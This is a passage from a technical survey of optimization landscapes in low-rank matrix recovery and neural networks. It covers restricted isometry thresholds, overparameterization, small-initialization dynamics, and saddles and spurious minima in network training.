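On the axis perpendicular to the solution, x = (0, x₂), so p = −1, q = 0 and s = x₂². The loss there is 2 − 2s + 2s², which has its minimum of 1.5 at s = ½. The subtracted term lowers the loss when x has a wrong component along the second axis, because that component makes the error point more nearly along diag(1, −1). If x₁ then moves away from zero, the first term changes by −3x₁² to second order, which alone would lower the loss, but the subtracted term contributes +3x₁² and cancels it exactly. At (0, 1/√2) the gradient is zero and the Hessian is diag(0, 8).

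Zhang and colleagues ran stochastic gradient descent on this example 100,000 times from Gaussian random starts, with 1,000 steps per run. It failed to recover M* in 12.1% of the runs. The point they call a local minimum is a degenerate saddle, because along the curve x₂² = ½ − 2x₁² the loss is 1.5 − 6x₁⁴, which falls slightly as x₁ grows. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.001 needs about 200,000 steps to escape from x₁ = 0.01, so some of the failed runs may have been slow rather than permanently stuck. For any δ strictly above 1/2, there are counterexamples that do have a spurious local minimum.

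The team also tested two larger problems with n = 12, each with 1,000 random starts and 10,000 steps per run. With rank 1 and δ = 1/2, 59 runs failed. With rank 2 and δ = 0.973, none failed, although the problem was built to have a spurious minimum and runs started at that minimum stayed there. Most other problems they generated behaved like the second one. A δ above 1/2 therefore removes the guarantee, but it is a poor predictor of how often a random start will fail.

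### Higher rank, non-symmetric matrices and noise

Numerical experiments in 2019 suggested that higher ranks might tolerate a larger δ. They do not. Zhang (2022), in *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization*, proved that a ratio of distortions below 3 is necessary and sufficient at every rank, as long as the number of columns of X equals the rank of M*. (Extra columns change the threshold, as the next section explains.)

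Non-symmetric matrices, where the unknowns are two factors U and V with M = UVᵀ, took longer to analyze. Earlier proofs added a penalty to keep the factors balanced. Without the penalty, the best known condition was δ < 1/3 until *Sharp recovery and landscape guarantees for the nonconvex matrix LASSO* (McRae and Zhang, 2026) improved it to δ < 1/2.

| Problem | Sufficient δ at rank 2r | Can it be improved? | Source |
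|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | below 1/5 | yes | Ge and colleagues |
| Symmetric, M* of rank 1 | below 1/2 | no | Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei |
| Symmetric, any rank | below 1/2 | no | Zhang, 2022 |
| Non-symmetric, balancing penalty | at most 1/20 | yes | Ge and colleagues |
| Non-symmetric, no penalty | below 1/2 | no | McRae and Zhang |

The counterexample of McRae and Zhang has the same form at every rank, and the example above is its rank-1 case. The measurements preserve squared size exactly except along one direction, where they reduce it to a third. That direction is the difference between M* and a matrix of the same size whose rows and columns are perpendicular to those of M*. The trap is half of this perpendicular matrix.

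Noise adds an unknown error ξᵢ to each measurement, so the best possible guarantee is that every second-order stationary point is close to M*. *Absence of spurious solutions far from ground truth* attributes the 1/2 threshold for noisy data to work published in 2022. *Over-parameterization Is Neither Robust nor Fragile in Matrix Sensing* (2026) cites a result of Ma and Sojoudi that bounds the distance from M* by a multiple of the noise when δ < 1/3.

 

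The bound of McRae and Zhang is explicit. With as many columns as the true rank, it is

‖M − M*‖ ≤ √(2r) · N / (½ − δ),

where N is the largest singular value of (1/m) Σᵢ ξᵢAᵢ. For Gaussian measurements of an n × n matrix and noise of standard deviation σ, N is about 2σ√(n/m). With n = 100, r = 2, m = 10,000 and δ = ¼, the total error over all 10,000 entries is at most about 1.6σ. The threshold is not specific to squared errors either: *Absence of spurious solutions far from ground truth* (2024) credits Bi and colleagues with extending it to general low-rank problems.

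Convex methods, which optimize over the full matrix, work for δ up to 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 at rank 2r. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (Zhang, 2026) proves that global minima of the factored loss, with a penalty on the size of the factors, stay accurate up to the same threshold. For δ between 0.5 and 0.71, a global minimum of this loss is therefore still a good estimate, but gradient descent may not reach it.

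### Good starting points when δ is above 1/2

Above the threshold, a good start can replace the global guarantee. For a rank-one M*, Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei prove that a method that never raises the loss, and that converges to a second-order stationary point, recovers M* if

f(x₀) < (1 − δ)² f(0).

They state this for δ of at least 0.787. For δ between 0.5 and 0.787, the start must satisfy f(x₀) < 0.38(1 − δ) f(0). In the proof, a low loss forces x₀x₀ᵀ to be close to M*, because the measurements multiply squared sizes by at least 1 − δ. Close to the solution, only a δ near 1 allows a spurious minimum, as the table of wrong points shows.

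This condition is hard for a starting point to meet. If x₀ makes an angle φ with the solution, then ‖x₀x₀ᵀ − M*‖² is at least (1 − cos⁴φ)‖M*‖², whatever the length of x₀. Even with the most favourable distortion, f(x₀)/f(0) is then at least (1 − δ)(1 − cos⁴φ)/(1 + δ). This bound is below (1 − δ)² only if cos²φ > δ. For δ = 0.9, the start must lie within about 18° of the solution or its negative. A random start in n dimensions typically has cos²φ near 1/n, so in high dimension it almost never meets the condition. Users would need a spectral start or prior knowledge of the solution.

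### How many measurements this takes

If the entries of the Aᵢ are independent Gaussians, then with high probability a number of measurements m of order kn/δ² gives a restricted isometry constant of δ at rank k. At rank 2r, m is of order nr/δ². Up to the same constant factor, a threshold of 1/5 therefore requires 25nr measurements and a threshold of 1/2 requires 4nr, which is 6.25 times fewer.

In practice, fewer measurements can be enough. McRae and Zhang ran a local method from random starts on a 50 × 51 matrix of rank 2, which has 198 free parameters, using 475 Gaussian measurements. With a search rank of 2, they observed a benign landscape. The formula with δ = ½ and a constant of 1 gives about 1,600 measurements.

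### Measurements that fail the condition

The main objection to these theorems is that few real measurements satisfy their assumptions. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2018 that measurement maps in applications usually have a ratio of distortions between 100 and 10,000, which means a δ of at least 0.98. They also proved that for almost any solution z and any wrong point x, some measurements with δ < 1 make x a strict local minimum. More measurements do not necessarily help. In the example with two unknowns, three independent measurements determine the three free entries of the symmetric matrix M*, so solving three linear equations would recover it, but gradient descent can still stall.

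The guarantee can also fail when X is constrained. *Nonnegative Low-rank Matrix Recovery Can Have Spurious Local Minima* (2025) proves that if the entries of X must be nonnegative, spurious local minima exist at arbitrarily small δ. The standard argument does not apply because it moves X towards the nearest rotated copy of X*, and a rotated copy usually has negative entries.

Measurements of the form aᵢbᵢᵀ take little memory to store and little computation to apply, but they fail the condition because measuring the matrix a₁b₁ᵀ itself gives one very large value. For random vectors of lengths near √d₁ and √d₂, this value alone makes the measured squared size about d₁d₂/m times the true one, or 50 times when d₁ = d₂ = 1,000 and m = 20,000.

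McRae (2026), in *Low-rank matrix recovery landscapes beyond RIP with application to rank-one measurements*, replaces the upper half of the condition. The measurements still must not shrink any difference M − M* too much, but the limit on how much they can exaggerate a matrix now applies only in the tangent space of M*, the directions in which M* can move while keeping its rank to first order. Because M* does not depend on the measurements, a random aᵢbᵢᵀ is almost perpendicular to this space, so the large value above does no harm.

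The two bounds must be within a factor of about 1.42 of each other, stricter than the factor of 3 for ordinary restricted isometry. It is enough to take m of order r(d₁ + d₂) log(d₁ + d₂) random measurements, within a logarithmic factor of the number of free parameters. Without noise, every second-order stationary point then gives M* exactly. The theorem does not cover phase retrieval, where aᵢ = bᵢ. For a Gaussian vector a and symmetric M, the average of (aᵀMa)² is 2‖M‖² + (tr M)², so these measurements distort norms even with unlimited data.

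### Matrix completion

Matrix completion also fails the condition, since an unobserved entry rules out any δ below 1. Its landscape theorems, which began with Ge, Lee and Ma in 2016, rely instead on an incoherent M* and a penalty on long rows of X. Incoherence makes the sampling nearly preserve sizes in the tangent space of M*, but McRae's theorem needs the lower bound to hold for every candidate M. Without the penalty, a candidate could concentrate its weight on unobserved entries.

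Josz and Li (2023), in *Certifying the absence of spurious local minima at infinity*, give an example of what can happen without it. Three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are known, all equal to 1, and the search is for a matrix of rank 1:

f = (x₁y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₁ − 1)² + (x₂y₂ − 1)².

The missing entry is x₁y₂, which should also be 1. The critical points are the global minima, two families of strict saddles with loss 2, and a strict saddle at the origin with loss 3. The landscape is therefore benign, but gradient descent failed from 3 of 10 random starts.

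The failed runs went off to infinity. At (x₁, x₂, y₁, y₂) = (10, −0.1, 0.1, −10), for example, the three observed products are 1, −0.01 and 1, so the loss is 1.02, while the missing entry is −100. Because x₂ and y₁ have opposite signs, their product is negative, and shrinking both brings it closer to 1. To keep the other two products near 1, x₁ and y₂ must then grow. The loss falls towards 1 without reaching it. This does not contradict the theorem on avoiding saddles, which assumes that the iterates converge. A penalty on long rows blocks this path because x₁ and y₂ are the rows that grow. Josz and Li also prove that matrix sensing under restricted isometry has no spurious minima at infinity.

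Other work drops the penalty and analyzes particular runs of gradient descent instead of the whole landscape. *Convergence of Gradient Descent with Small Initialization for Unregularized Matrix Completion* (2024) shows that the rows of the iterates stay short when the initialization is small. *Global Convergence Analysis of Vanilla Gradient Descent for Asymmetric Matrix Completion* (2025) proves that plain gradient descent with spectral initialization converges geometrically for non-symmetric matrices.

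Such results can need far fewer entries. *Near-Optimal Nonconvex Matrix Completion* (2026) analyses Riemannian gradient descent, which moves directly on the set of rank-r matrices, from a specially computed start. The method needs of order μnr log n log(nκ) observed entries, where μ measures incoherence and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest non-zero singular value of M*. Each step then multiplies the error by at most 3/8. For n = 1,000,000, r = 10, μ = 2 and κ = 10, this number of entries is about 0.4% of the matrix, ignoring constants. The landscape theorem of Ge and colleagues requires a fraction of order μ³r⁴κ⁴(log n)/n of the entries, which for the same matrix, again ignoring constants, is about 11,000 times as many entries as the matrix has.

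## Extra rank and small starting points in low-rank recovery

The threshold of δ = 1/2 for matrix sensing applies when X has exactly as many columns as the rank of M*. Users rarely know that rank, so they often give X more columns than it needs. Here r* is the true rank of M*, and r now denotes the search rank, the number of columns of X. Extra columns can remove bad minima, but they also slow the end of the run.

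### Why a spare column opens a way down

In the earlier example with two unknowns and M* = diag(1, 0), gradient descent stalls at x = (0, 1/√2), where the loss is 1.5. Adding a component a along the first axis to the single column does not help, because the off-diagonal entries it creates in xxᵀ cancel the gain. If X has a second column, that column can hold the new component as (a, 0). This creates no off-diagonal entries, and the loss becomes 1.5 − 3a² + 2a⁴, which decreases as a moves away from zero.

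The same argument works for any convex loss φ of the matrix M = XXᵀ. Let S be the gradient of φ with respect to M, and suppose that X is a second-order stationary point with a column of zeros. Moving that column a small distance in a direction u changes the loss, to second order, by uᵀSu times the squared distance, so S cannot have a negative eigenvalue. Stationarity also gives SX = 0, so XXᵀ minimises φ over all positive semidefinite matrices. A bad local minimum must therefore have linearly independent columns. If r ≥ n there are no bad local minima, but X then has at least n² entries.

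Zhang worked out how many columns are enough when r is below n. Let κ be the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of φ, so κ describes the loss and not M*. If

r > ¼(κ − 1)² r*,

every second-order stationary point is a global minimum. With r = r* this is the earlier condition κ < 3. For matrix sensing κ = (1 + δ)/(1 − δ), so the condition becomes r > (δ/(1 − δ))² r*.

| δ | κ | r must exceed |
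|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4 | 2.25r* |
| 2/3 | 5 | 4r* |
| 0.8 | 9 | 16r* |
| 0.9 | 19 | 81r* |
| 0.98 | 99 | 2,401r* |

The condition is exact for r* = 1. In the counterexample, M* = zzᵀ for a vector z of length 1, and the trap has r columns perpendicular to z and to each other, each with squared length 1/(1 + √r). The loss has κ = 1 + 2√r, which is 3 for one column and 5 for four. Each column must be long enough for its off-diagonal entries to prevent descent. But r long columns in wrong directions add up to a large error, and a loss can have a trap there only if its curvature is very uneven.

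For r* = 2, Zhang built a problem with n = 5 and κ ≈ 3.83 that has a trap at r = 3. He ran gradient descent with momentum from 100 starts within 0.05 of the trap. About 95 runs failed with three columns, and none failed with four, although the theorem requires more than four.

The theorem has limited practical value because, as the last rows of the table show, the ratios of 100 or more that are common in applications require thousands of columns per unit of true rank. The theorem also assumes that κ bounds the curvature in every direction, including directions of high rank. With fewer measurements, δ has to hold for errors XXᵀ − M* of rank up to r + r*, and it tends to grow with r. Too many columns can therefore bring bad minima back. McRae (2026), in *Phase retrieval and matrix sensing via benign and overparametrized nonconvex optimization*, credits Zhang with an example.

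Extra columns do not reduce the number of Gaussian measurements needed either. Up to the same constant, the earlier count of kn/δ² at rank k gives 8nr* for r = r* and δ = 1/2, and 11.25nr* for r = 4r* and δ = 2/3. Extra columns help when the measurements are fixed and somewhat too distorted for r = r*.

### Phase retrieval with a few extra columns

In phase retrieval the measurement matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ have no negative eigenvalues, and neither do XXᵀ and M*. McRae uses this to replace restricted isometry with two weaker conditions:

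- the measurements must not shrink XXᵀ − M* too much, for X with any number of columns;
- the largest eigenvalue of G = (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢaᵢaᵢᵀ must be bounded.

As in McRae's theorem for measurements aᵢbᵢᵀ, the upper bound concerns only the true solution, so large measured values elsewhere do not violate it. The lower bound can hold at high rank because the error XXᵀ − M* splits into a low-rank part and a part without negative eigenvalues. Measurements of the second part are all nonnegative, so they cannot cancel in the average.

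The proof moves one column of X at a time in the same direction u and adds up the r curvatures. The term uᵀSu, which is negative if u leads down, appears r times. The upward terms together stay below a bound that depends on XXᵀ but not on r. For exact data it follows that at a second-order stationary point

(1/m) Σᵢ ⟨aᵢaᵢᵀ, XXᵀ − M*⟩² ≤ 2/(r + 2) · g · D²,

where g is the largest eigenvalue of G and D is the distance from X to the nearest rotated copy of the solution. As r grows, the right-hand side shrinks, until only XXᵀ = M* satisfies the inequality.

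With Gaussian vectors and m at least a constant times n, a search rank of order 1 + (n log n)/m is enough. This rank is constant when m is of order n log n, and about log n when m is of order n. The same holds for many other random vectors. Vectors of random signs work only if no entry of x* dominates the rest, because their squared inner product with every coordinate vector is 1.

McRae also covers a matrix M* of rank r* measured with matrices aᵢaᵢᵀ, where the vectors aᵢ are Gaussian. His guarantee then requires a search rank at least of order (1 + (n log n)/m) times the sum of the eigenvalues of M* divided by the smallest non-zero one. For eigenvalues 10 and 1, that ratio is 11, although the rank is 2. He leaves open whether this dependence is necessary.

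His experiments suggest that the constant is small in practice. He tried one, two and three columns on 100 random problems with n = 50 and a few measurements per unknown. Three columns recovered the signal every time, while one or two columns failed on some of the problems.

#### The amplitude loss

The factor log n comes from G, which weights each vector by its measurement. In the earlier example with n = 10,000 and m = 50,000, the largest measurement is about 18, and it alone adds about 18n/m = 3.6 to the largest eigenvalue of G. The amplitude loss, which compares the length of aᵢᵀX with √yᵢ, avoids this weight. For real, exact data, McRae proves that every second-order stationary point satisfies

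(1/m) Σᵢ (‖aᵢᵀX‖ − √yᵢ)² ≤ 1/(r − 1) · (1/m) Σᵢ ‖aᵢᵀ(X* − XR)‖²

for any matrix R with r rows. The same vector a₁ now adds only n/m = 0.2 to the relevant eigenvalue, so a constant search rank is enough with m of order n.

The bound gives no guarantee for r = 1. With a single real column, aᵢᵀx can change sign only by passing through zero, where the loss has an upward kink. With two columns, aᵢᵀX is a point in the plane and can move around zero without touching it. For complex data, 2r − 1 replaces r − 1 because a single complex number can already move around zero.

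The smooth version of the problem that McRae also analyses uses the identity

(‖v‖ − b)² = min over unit vectors u of ‖v − bu‖²

and gives every measurement its own unit vector uᵢ. For fixed uᵢ, least squares gives the best X, so the remaining problem is a smooth quadratic function of the uᵢ. It has mr unknowns instead of nr.

### Starting near zero

These landscape results don't show that gradient descent recovers the true matrix when X has so many columns that wrong matrices also fit the data. Suppose n = 200, r* = 5, r = 180 and m = 10,000. A symmetric 200 × 200 matrix has 20,100 free entries, so many matrices reach zero loss. Gradient descent can stop at any of them, depending on where it starts.

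In *Algorithmic Regularization in Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing and Neural Networks with Quadratic Activations*, Li, Ma and Zhang (2017) proved that gradient descent approximately recovers M* even when r = n, if it starts from a small multiple α of an orthonormal matrix. In *Small random initialization is akin to spectral learning*, Stöger and Soltanolkotabi (2021) extended this to random starts and any r ≥ r*, and explained how gradient descent behaves in its early steps.

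The gradient of the matrix sensing loss is

∇f(X) = (1/m) Σᵢ ⟨Aᵢ, XXᵀ − M*⟩Aᵢ · X.

When X is tiny, XXᵀ is negligible next to M*, and the gradient is close to −GX, where G = (1/m) Σᵢ yᵢAᵢ. After t steps, therefore,

Xₜ ≈ (I + ηG)ᵗ X₀.

This is the power method, which finds the leading eigenvectors of a matrix by multiplying by it repeatedly. If the measurements nearly preserve the size of low-rank matrices, G is close to M*, so it has r* large eigenvalues and n − r* small ones. With η = ¼, a component along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 grows 87-fold in 20 steps, while one with eigenvalue 0.1 grows 1.6-fold. The run therefore finds the same leading eigenvectors of G that a spectral start uses.

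This separation depends on the factored form, in which each component grows in proportion to its current size. Gradient descent on M itself adds a multiple of G at each step, so the small eigenvalues grow steadily too. Li and colleagues found in experiments that this method generalised worse than the factored version, even when they removed the negative eigenvalues after each step.

#### The three phases

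Let σ be the smallest non-zero singular value of X*. Stöger and Soltanolkotabi bound the length of each phase by 1/(ησ²) times a logarithm.

1. In the alignment phase, the leading directions of X turn towards those of G. The logarithm is that of a multiple of √(n/r) for r ≤ n, so extra columns shorten this phase. A random subspace with more dimensions starts closer to the r* directions it has to contain.
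2. In the growth phase, the r*-th singular value of X grows from order α to order σ, which takes log(σ/α) units of time. X has to keep r* sizeable directions, because there are saddles among the matrices of lower rank.
3. In the refinement phase, the error shrinks geometrically, down to a floor set by whatever the start left in the unneeded directions.

The final relative error is at most of order α^(21/16) times powers of n and of the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value of X*. Making the starting point 1,000 times smaller lowers this bound by a factor of about 8,700 and adds a number of steps proportional to log 1,000.

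The theorem requires a much smaller α when the singular values of X* differ. With r = n = 200 and equal singular values, α has to be below about 0.001, ignoring constants. If the largest singular value is twice the smallest, the limit is about 10⁻²³. The limit shrinks exponentially with the square of this ratio, which probably reflects the proof more than the behavior of gradient descent.

The number of measurements required does not depend on r, because the proof uses restricted isometry only at rank 2r* + 1. For Gaussian measurements and equal singular values, m of order nr*² is enough. The theorem also covers r = r*, where it gives a polynomial time bound for plain gradient descent under restricted isometry alone.

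#### How long the good solution lasts

For exact data and r = n, Li and colleagues also give a window of steps in which the squared error stays below a constant times α√n. If the non-zero eigenvalues of M* are equal to 1, the window runs from about log(n/α)/η to 1/(η√(nα)), ignoring constants. With n = 100 and α = 10⁻⁶, it runs from 18/η to 100/η. Reducing α to 10⁻¹⁰ delays the start only to 28/η but moves the end to 10,000/η.

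Stöger and Soltanolkotabi compared small and large starts by running the example with r = 180 for 400,000 steps. From α = 0.001, the error in M and the loss both fell quickly and then slowly. From α = 0.5, the loss fell geometrically to machine precision, but the error in M barely changed because the run had found one of the many wrong matrices that fit the data. When r is this large, a loss of zero therefore doesn't prove that the run has recovered M*.

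### What the extra columns cost

Small starting points cause long plateaus. With step size η = ¼ and starting scale α = 0.001, a component with eigenvalue 1 takes about 31 steps to reach full size. One with eigenvalue 0.01 has to grow 100-fold at 0.25% per step, which takes about 1,800 steps. Between these two times the loss is nearly flat, which a user could mistake for convergence.

Memory and computation per step grow in proportion to r. For n = 1,000,000 and r* = 10, a factor with 40 columns has 40 million entries, compared with 10 million for a factor with r* columns.

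Extra columns can also fit noise. Suppose we observe every entry of the matrix with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, and the noise matrix is symmetric. Its largest eigenvalues are near 2s√n. If the signal is strong, a global minimum with r = r* has a squared error of about 2nr*s². Each extra column fits one noise eigenvalue and adds as much as about 4ns², so doubling the search rank from r* to 2r* can triple the squared error.

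A small start delays this effect. If the signal's eigenvalues are 1 and the noise's are 0.1, then with η = ¼ and α = 0.001 the signal reaches full size after about 31 steps and the noise after about 230. Stopping between those two times gives a better estimate than running to the minimum. Extra columns add less error in phase retrieval, where McRae's error bound for the quartic loss does not grow with r because the measurements constrain those columns.

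#### Slow convergence at the end

When r = r*, gradient descent reduces the error by a constant factor per step near the solution. A spare column removes this property, because it has to shrink to zero and the loss is nearly flat there. If z is the length of the spare column and the whole matrix is visible, a gradient step is

z ← z − ηz³.

The spare column contributes z² to the error, and this contribution falls like 1/(2ηt). With η = ¼, reaching 10⁻⁶ takes about two million steps. A start at z = 0.001 has this accuracy from the beginning, but halving the error from there takes about two million steps.

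Xiong, Ding and Du (2023), in *How Over-Parameterization Slows Down Gradient Descent in Matrix Sensing*, proved that this slowness is unavoidable for gradient descent on XXᵀ from a small random start. After an initial period, the squared error is at least of order α⁴/t². Earlier results had shown that it falls at least as fast as 1/t².

### Ways to restore fast convergence

Xiong and colleagues also found that two separate factors F and G, with M = FGᵀ, avoid the slowdown even if M* is symmetric. A spare column now has an entry f in one factor and g in the other, and the steps are

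f ← f − ηfg², g ← g − ηgf².

The difference f² − g² hardly changes during the run. If it is positive, f cannot shrink to zero, and g converges geometrically because each step multiplies it by 1 − ηf². The balancing penalty used in the proofs for non-symmetric matrices would remove this difference.

The rate can still be very low, because f is about the size of the starting point. With f = 0.001 and η = ¼, halving g takes about 2.8 million steps, which is no better than the symmetric case at first. The advantage appears later, because the halving time stays the same, whereas in the symmetric case it doubles each time. Xiong and colleagues therefore transform F and G once, near the solution, to make them more unequal, and prove a rate that does not depend on α. For example, multiplying f by 1,000 and dividing g by 1,000 leaves their product unchanged and makes g shrink by 25% per step.

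A second remedy rescales the gradient. In *Preconditioned Gradient Descent for Over-Parameterized Nonconvex Matrix Factorization*, Zhang, Fattahi and Zhang (2025) multiply it by the inverse of the small r × r matrix XᵀX + λI, where λ shrinks as the error does. For the spare column, the step becomes z ← z − ηz³/(z² + λ), which is close to (1 − η)z when λ is much smaller than z². Convergence is then geometric and no longer slows down when the eigenvalues of M* differ widely. With noisy data, the method's error is of the best possible order. *Efficient Over-parameterized Matrix Sensing from Noisy Measurements via Alternating Preconditioned Gradient Descent* (2025) gives a variant that updates the factors in turn.

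*On the Benefits of Weight Normalization for Overparameterized Matrix Sensing* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) instead changes the unknowns by writing M = QΘQᵀ, where Q has r perpendicular columns of length 1 and Θ is a symmetric r × r matrix. A spare direction now corresponds to an eigenvalue of Θ that has to reach zero. Because this eigenvalue enters M directly rather than as a square, gradient descent shrinks it by a constant factor per step. The method does not need a small starting point, and its guaranteed rate improves with r. For n = 200, r* = 5 and equal eigenvalues, the guaranteed rate is about 20 times faster with r = 20 than with r = 10.

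For r = 2r*, this guarantee requires the number of measurements m to grow like n⁷, although a symmetric matrix has only about n²/2 free entries. With that many measurements, a user could solve for the entries of M* directly, so the theorem explains the method's speed better than it explains recovery from few measurements.

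## Neural networks: what carries over and what does not

A neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, applies a fixed non-linear function (the activation) to every number in the result, and repeats this for several layers. Without the activations, the network just multiplies its input by a product of matrices, and fitting it with squared error is close to finding M = UVᵀ in matrix sensing. Such a deep linear network can represent only linear functions, but its loss is still non-convex in the weights, so researchers can use it to study how depth affects the landscape separately from the activations.

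Baldi and Hornik's 1989 theorem covers linear networks with two layers. Kawaguchi proved in 2016 that in linear networks of any depth and width, every local minimum is global and every other critical point is a saddle. With three or more layers, however, some of these saddles are degenerate, so the networks have the first of the two benign properties but not the second.

### Two weights and three weights

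The smallest examples have one number per layer. With two layers the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². Its Hessian at the origin has zeros on the diagonal and −1 in the other two places, so the eigenvalues are 1 and −1 and the origin is a strict saddle. With three layers the loss is

½(w₁w₂w₃ − 1)² = ½ − w₁w₂w₃ + ½(w₁w₂w₃)².

The loss has no quadratic terms at the origin, so its Hessian there is zero. The loss still falls when all three weights grow together, because near the origin it is about ½ − s³ when w₁ = w₂ = w₃ = s. The origin is therefore a degenerate saddle.

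The remaining critical points with non-zero loss are those where exactly two weights are zero. At (0, 0, c) the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian is −|c|, so the point is a strict saddle. This eigenvalue approaches zero as c does, so there is no single γ > 0 for which it is at most −γ at all of these saddles.

A random start still avoids the origin. Under gradient flow, each squared weight changes at the same rate, 2(1 − P)P, where P = w₁w₂w₃, so the differences between the squared weights stay constant. A run can reach the origin only if all three weights start with equal absolute values, which has probability zero. This degenerate saddle is milder than the one in x³, which traps half of all nearby starts, but a run can still spend a long time near it.

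Suppose that all weights start at the same small positive value. With k layers, each weight w follows

dw/dt = wᵏ⁻¹(1 − wᵏ).

When w is small, its relative growth rate is constant with two layers, so w grows exponentially. With three layers, the relative growth rate is proportional to w, so 1/w falls by about 1 per unit of time, and w takes about 1,000 units to grow from 0.001 to order 1.

| Layers | Loss near the origin at equal weights s | Smallest eigenvalue at the origin | Time from 0.001 until the product is ½ |
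|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ½ − s² | −1 | 7 |
| 3 | ½ − s³ | 0 | 1,000 |
| 4 | ½ − s⁴ | 0 | 500,000 |

One unit of time corresponds to 1/η steps of gradient descent. Starting with weights ten times smaller adds 2.3 units with two layers, but multiplies the time by 10 with three layers and by 100 with four. Starting from weights of 0.5, a three-layer network takes only about one unit, so the degenerate saddle affects only runs that come close to it.

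### Plateaus in training

As in matrix sensing, small starting weights lead to simple solutions but cause a plateau at the start of training. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate its length for networks with smooth activations that pass through zero with positive slope, such as tanh. Suppose that q layers start with weights of size α and the rest with weights of order 1. Under gradient flow, the time to leave the saddle is of order

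- 1/Γ for q = 1;
- log(1/α)/Γ for q = 2;
- 1/(Γα^(q−2)) for q of 3 or more.

Here Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the average of the label times the input, so it measures how strongly the labels correlate linearly with the inputs. The exponent depends on the number of small layers, not the total depth. A 20-layer network in which only two layers start small escapes in logarithmic time, because the other layers pass the signal on without shrinking it. In the example with three weights, this corresponds to starting near (0, 0, 1), where the curvature is −1.

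The law carries over from linear networks because a smooth activation is almost linear near zero. In a linear network, gradient flow conserves the difference between the squared sizes of neighbouring layers, as it does for the three weights above. With an activation s, Rawal and DeWeese show that this difference changes at a rate that depends on zs′(z) − s(z), where z is the input to the activation. For tanh, this expression is about −⅔z³, which is less than one millionth in size at z = 0.01. The layers therefore stay nearly balanced until the run has left the saddle.

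Rawal and DeWeese tested the law with one to six small layers. For each number of layers, they fitted a single constant at the smallest α, and the formula then closely predicted the escape times at the other values of α. They also measured Γ on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. A constant fitted to one MNIST run predicted the escape times for other targets and starting sizes on both data sets. The predictions also held for gradient descent with finite steps and for stochastic gradient descent.

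The theorem covers only the first escape and requires Γ to be positive. If the labels have no linear correlation with the inputs, the leading term vanishes, and any escape from the saddle must come from higher-order effects, on a different timescale.

#### From one saddle to the next

Networks with several outputs can pass a series of saddles during training, which *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes for two-layer linear networks. As in matrix sensing from a small start, the network learns the strongest components of the target first. After it learns one component and before it learns the next, its prediction is the best approximation of the target at the current rank, which is a saddle of the loss. The time spent near each saddle grows like log(1/α), while the time taken to move to the next one does not depend on α.

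Non-linear networks do not always learn features one at a time. Rawal and DeWeese show that with a single output, a network learning a sum of several non-linear features leaves the first saddle only once. All the features start to grow together, in proportions that the target and the inputs fix in advance. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists proofs of saddle-to-saddle training for linear networks and for two-layer non-linear networks on particular data, and describes the whole course of training in deeper networks as an open problem.

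A plateau can also come late in training, at a point where the user would want to stop. In *Plateaus, Optima, and Overfitting in Multi-Layer Perceptrons* (2026), a very small non-linear network was trained on 100 samples for two million steps. The runs first stalled near one set of degenerate points, then moved slowly through states that were close to optimal on new data, and finally reached a solution that fitted the noise. On noisy data, the training error was nearly flat during the slow middle stage. The network performed better on new data during that stage than at the lowest training loss.

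### Whether saddles are the main obstacle

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) popularized the idea that saddles matter more than local minima in network training. Its argument starts from random functions. A critical point of a random function with n unknowns is a local minimum only if all n curvatures are positive. If each curvature were equally likely to be positive or negative, independently of the others, the probability of this would be 2⁻ⁿ, or about 10⁻³⁰ for n = 100. The curvatures are not independent, but physicists had found a similar result for random Gaussian functions, where critical points with high error almost always have many downward directions and nearly all local minima have an error close to that of the global minimum.

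Dauphin and colleagues checked whether neural networks follow this pattern. They trained a small network on reduced versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10, used Newton's method to find critical points, and computed the share of negative eigenvalues at each one. The share rose with the error, as it did in the random functions. Many eigenvalues were also close to zero, so the critical points were surrounded by flat regions.

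Dauphin and colleagues used Newton's method because it is attracted to saddles. It divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the eigenvalue, which reverses the step wherever the eigenvalue is negative. On 5x² − y², one Newton step from any point lands on the saddle at the origin. They propose dividing by the absolute value of the eigenvalue instead. Their method goes from (x, y) to (0, 2y), so y doubles at every step however weak the downward curvature is. In their experiments on deep and recurrent networks, it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

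The experiment shows that high saddles exist, but not that gradient descent comes near them, because it used Newton's method, which looks for critical points of every kind. The comparison with random functions is also limited because a network's loss has symmetries and structure that a random function lacks. *Scaling of learning time for high dimensional inputs* (2026) supports the main claim by calculating the number and position of the critical points in a model of unsupervised learning. It concludes that saddles are abundant and may be an important obstacle, and suggests that this could explain what Dauphin and colleagues found. Neither work establishes that bad local minima are rare in networks, and they are common in one simple class of networks.

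### Bad minima in small ReLU networks

The ReLU activation replaces negative numbers with zero. Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, study the network

x ↦ max(0, w₁ᵀx) + … + max(0, wₖᵀx),

where each of the k terms is a neuron and x is a Gaussian vector. A network of the same form, whose weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ are perpendicular and have length 1, produces the labels. Copying the vᵢ gives zero loss, the data are unlimited and noiseless, and the inputs are as regular as possible. The loss nevertheless has spurious local minima for every k from 6 to 20.

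The proof begins with an ordinary run of gradient descent that has stalled well above zero loss. At the final point the gradient is tiny but not exactly zero, so the point itself is not a minimum. Let g be the norm of the gradient there, λ the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and B a bound on the third derivatives nearby. At distance t from the point, the loss is higher by at least

−gt + ½λt² − (B/6)t³.

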